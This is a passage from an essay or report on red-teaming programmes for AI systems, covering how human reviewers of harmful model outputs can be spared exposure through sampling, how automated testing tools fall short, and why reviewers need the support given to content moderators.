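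Park and colleagues also found that people often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with little change. This could spare them from dwelling on each failure, but it weakens the human check that was the reason for having them read the replies. Reviewers have to engage with the material to judge it carefully, so a company that relies on their judgment can't fully protect them from it.

A red-teaming programme can reduce how much its staff read. Suppose software groups 3,500 replies by the flaw they show and finds 70 distinct flaws. Reviewers could read two examples of each, or 140 replies, in a little over two hours, and open more when the examples disagree. To catch the software's mistakes, they would also need to check a sample of the replies it had labelled harmless, though few of these should be upsetting.

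Of the 15 red teamers whom Ren and colleagues asked about automated tools, 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on the ones available, which they thought poorly suited to the job. The interviews were published in 2025, and the tools have improved quickly since. Even so, Pendse and colleagues expect people to be left with the cases that software handles worst, which may be stranger and more disturbing than today's average case. Gillespie and colleagues add that once a company describes its testing as automated, the remaining staff become easier to overlook and their support easier to cut.

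A programme that automates manipulation role-play should move the money for breaks, opt-outs and clinicians to the staff who review the results. Those reviewers spend all day reading the abusive text that automated testing finds, which is a content moderator's job even if their title is different.
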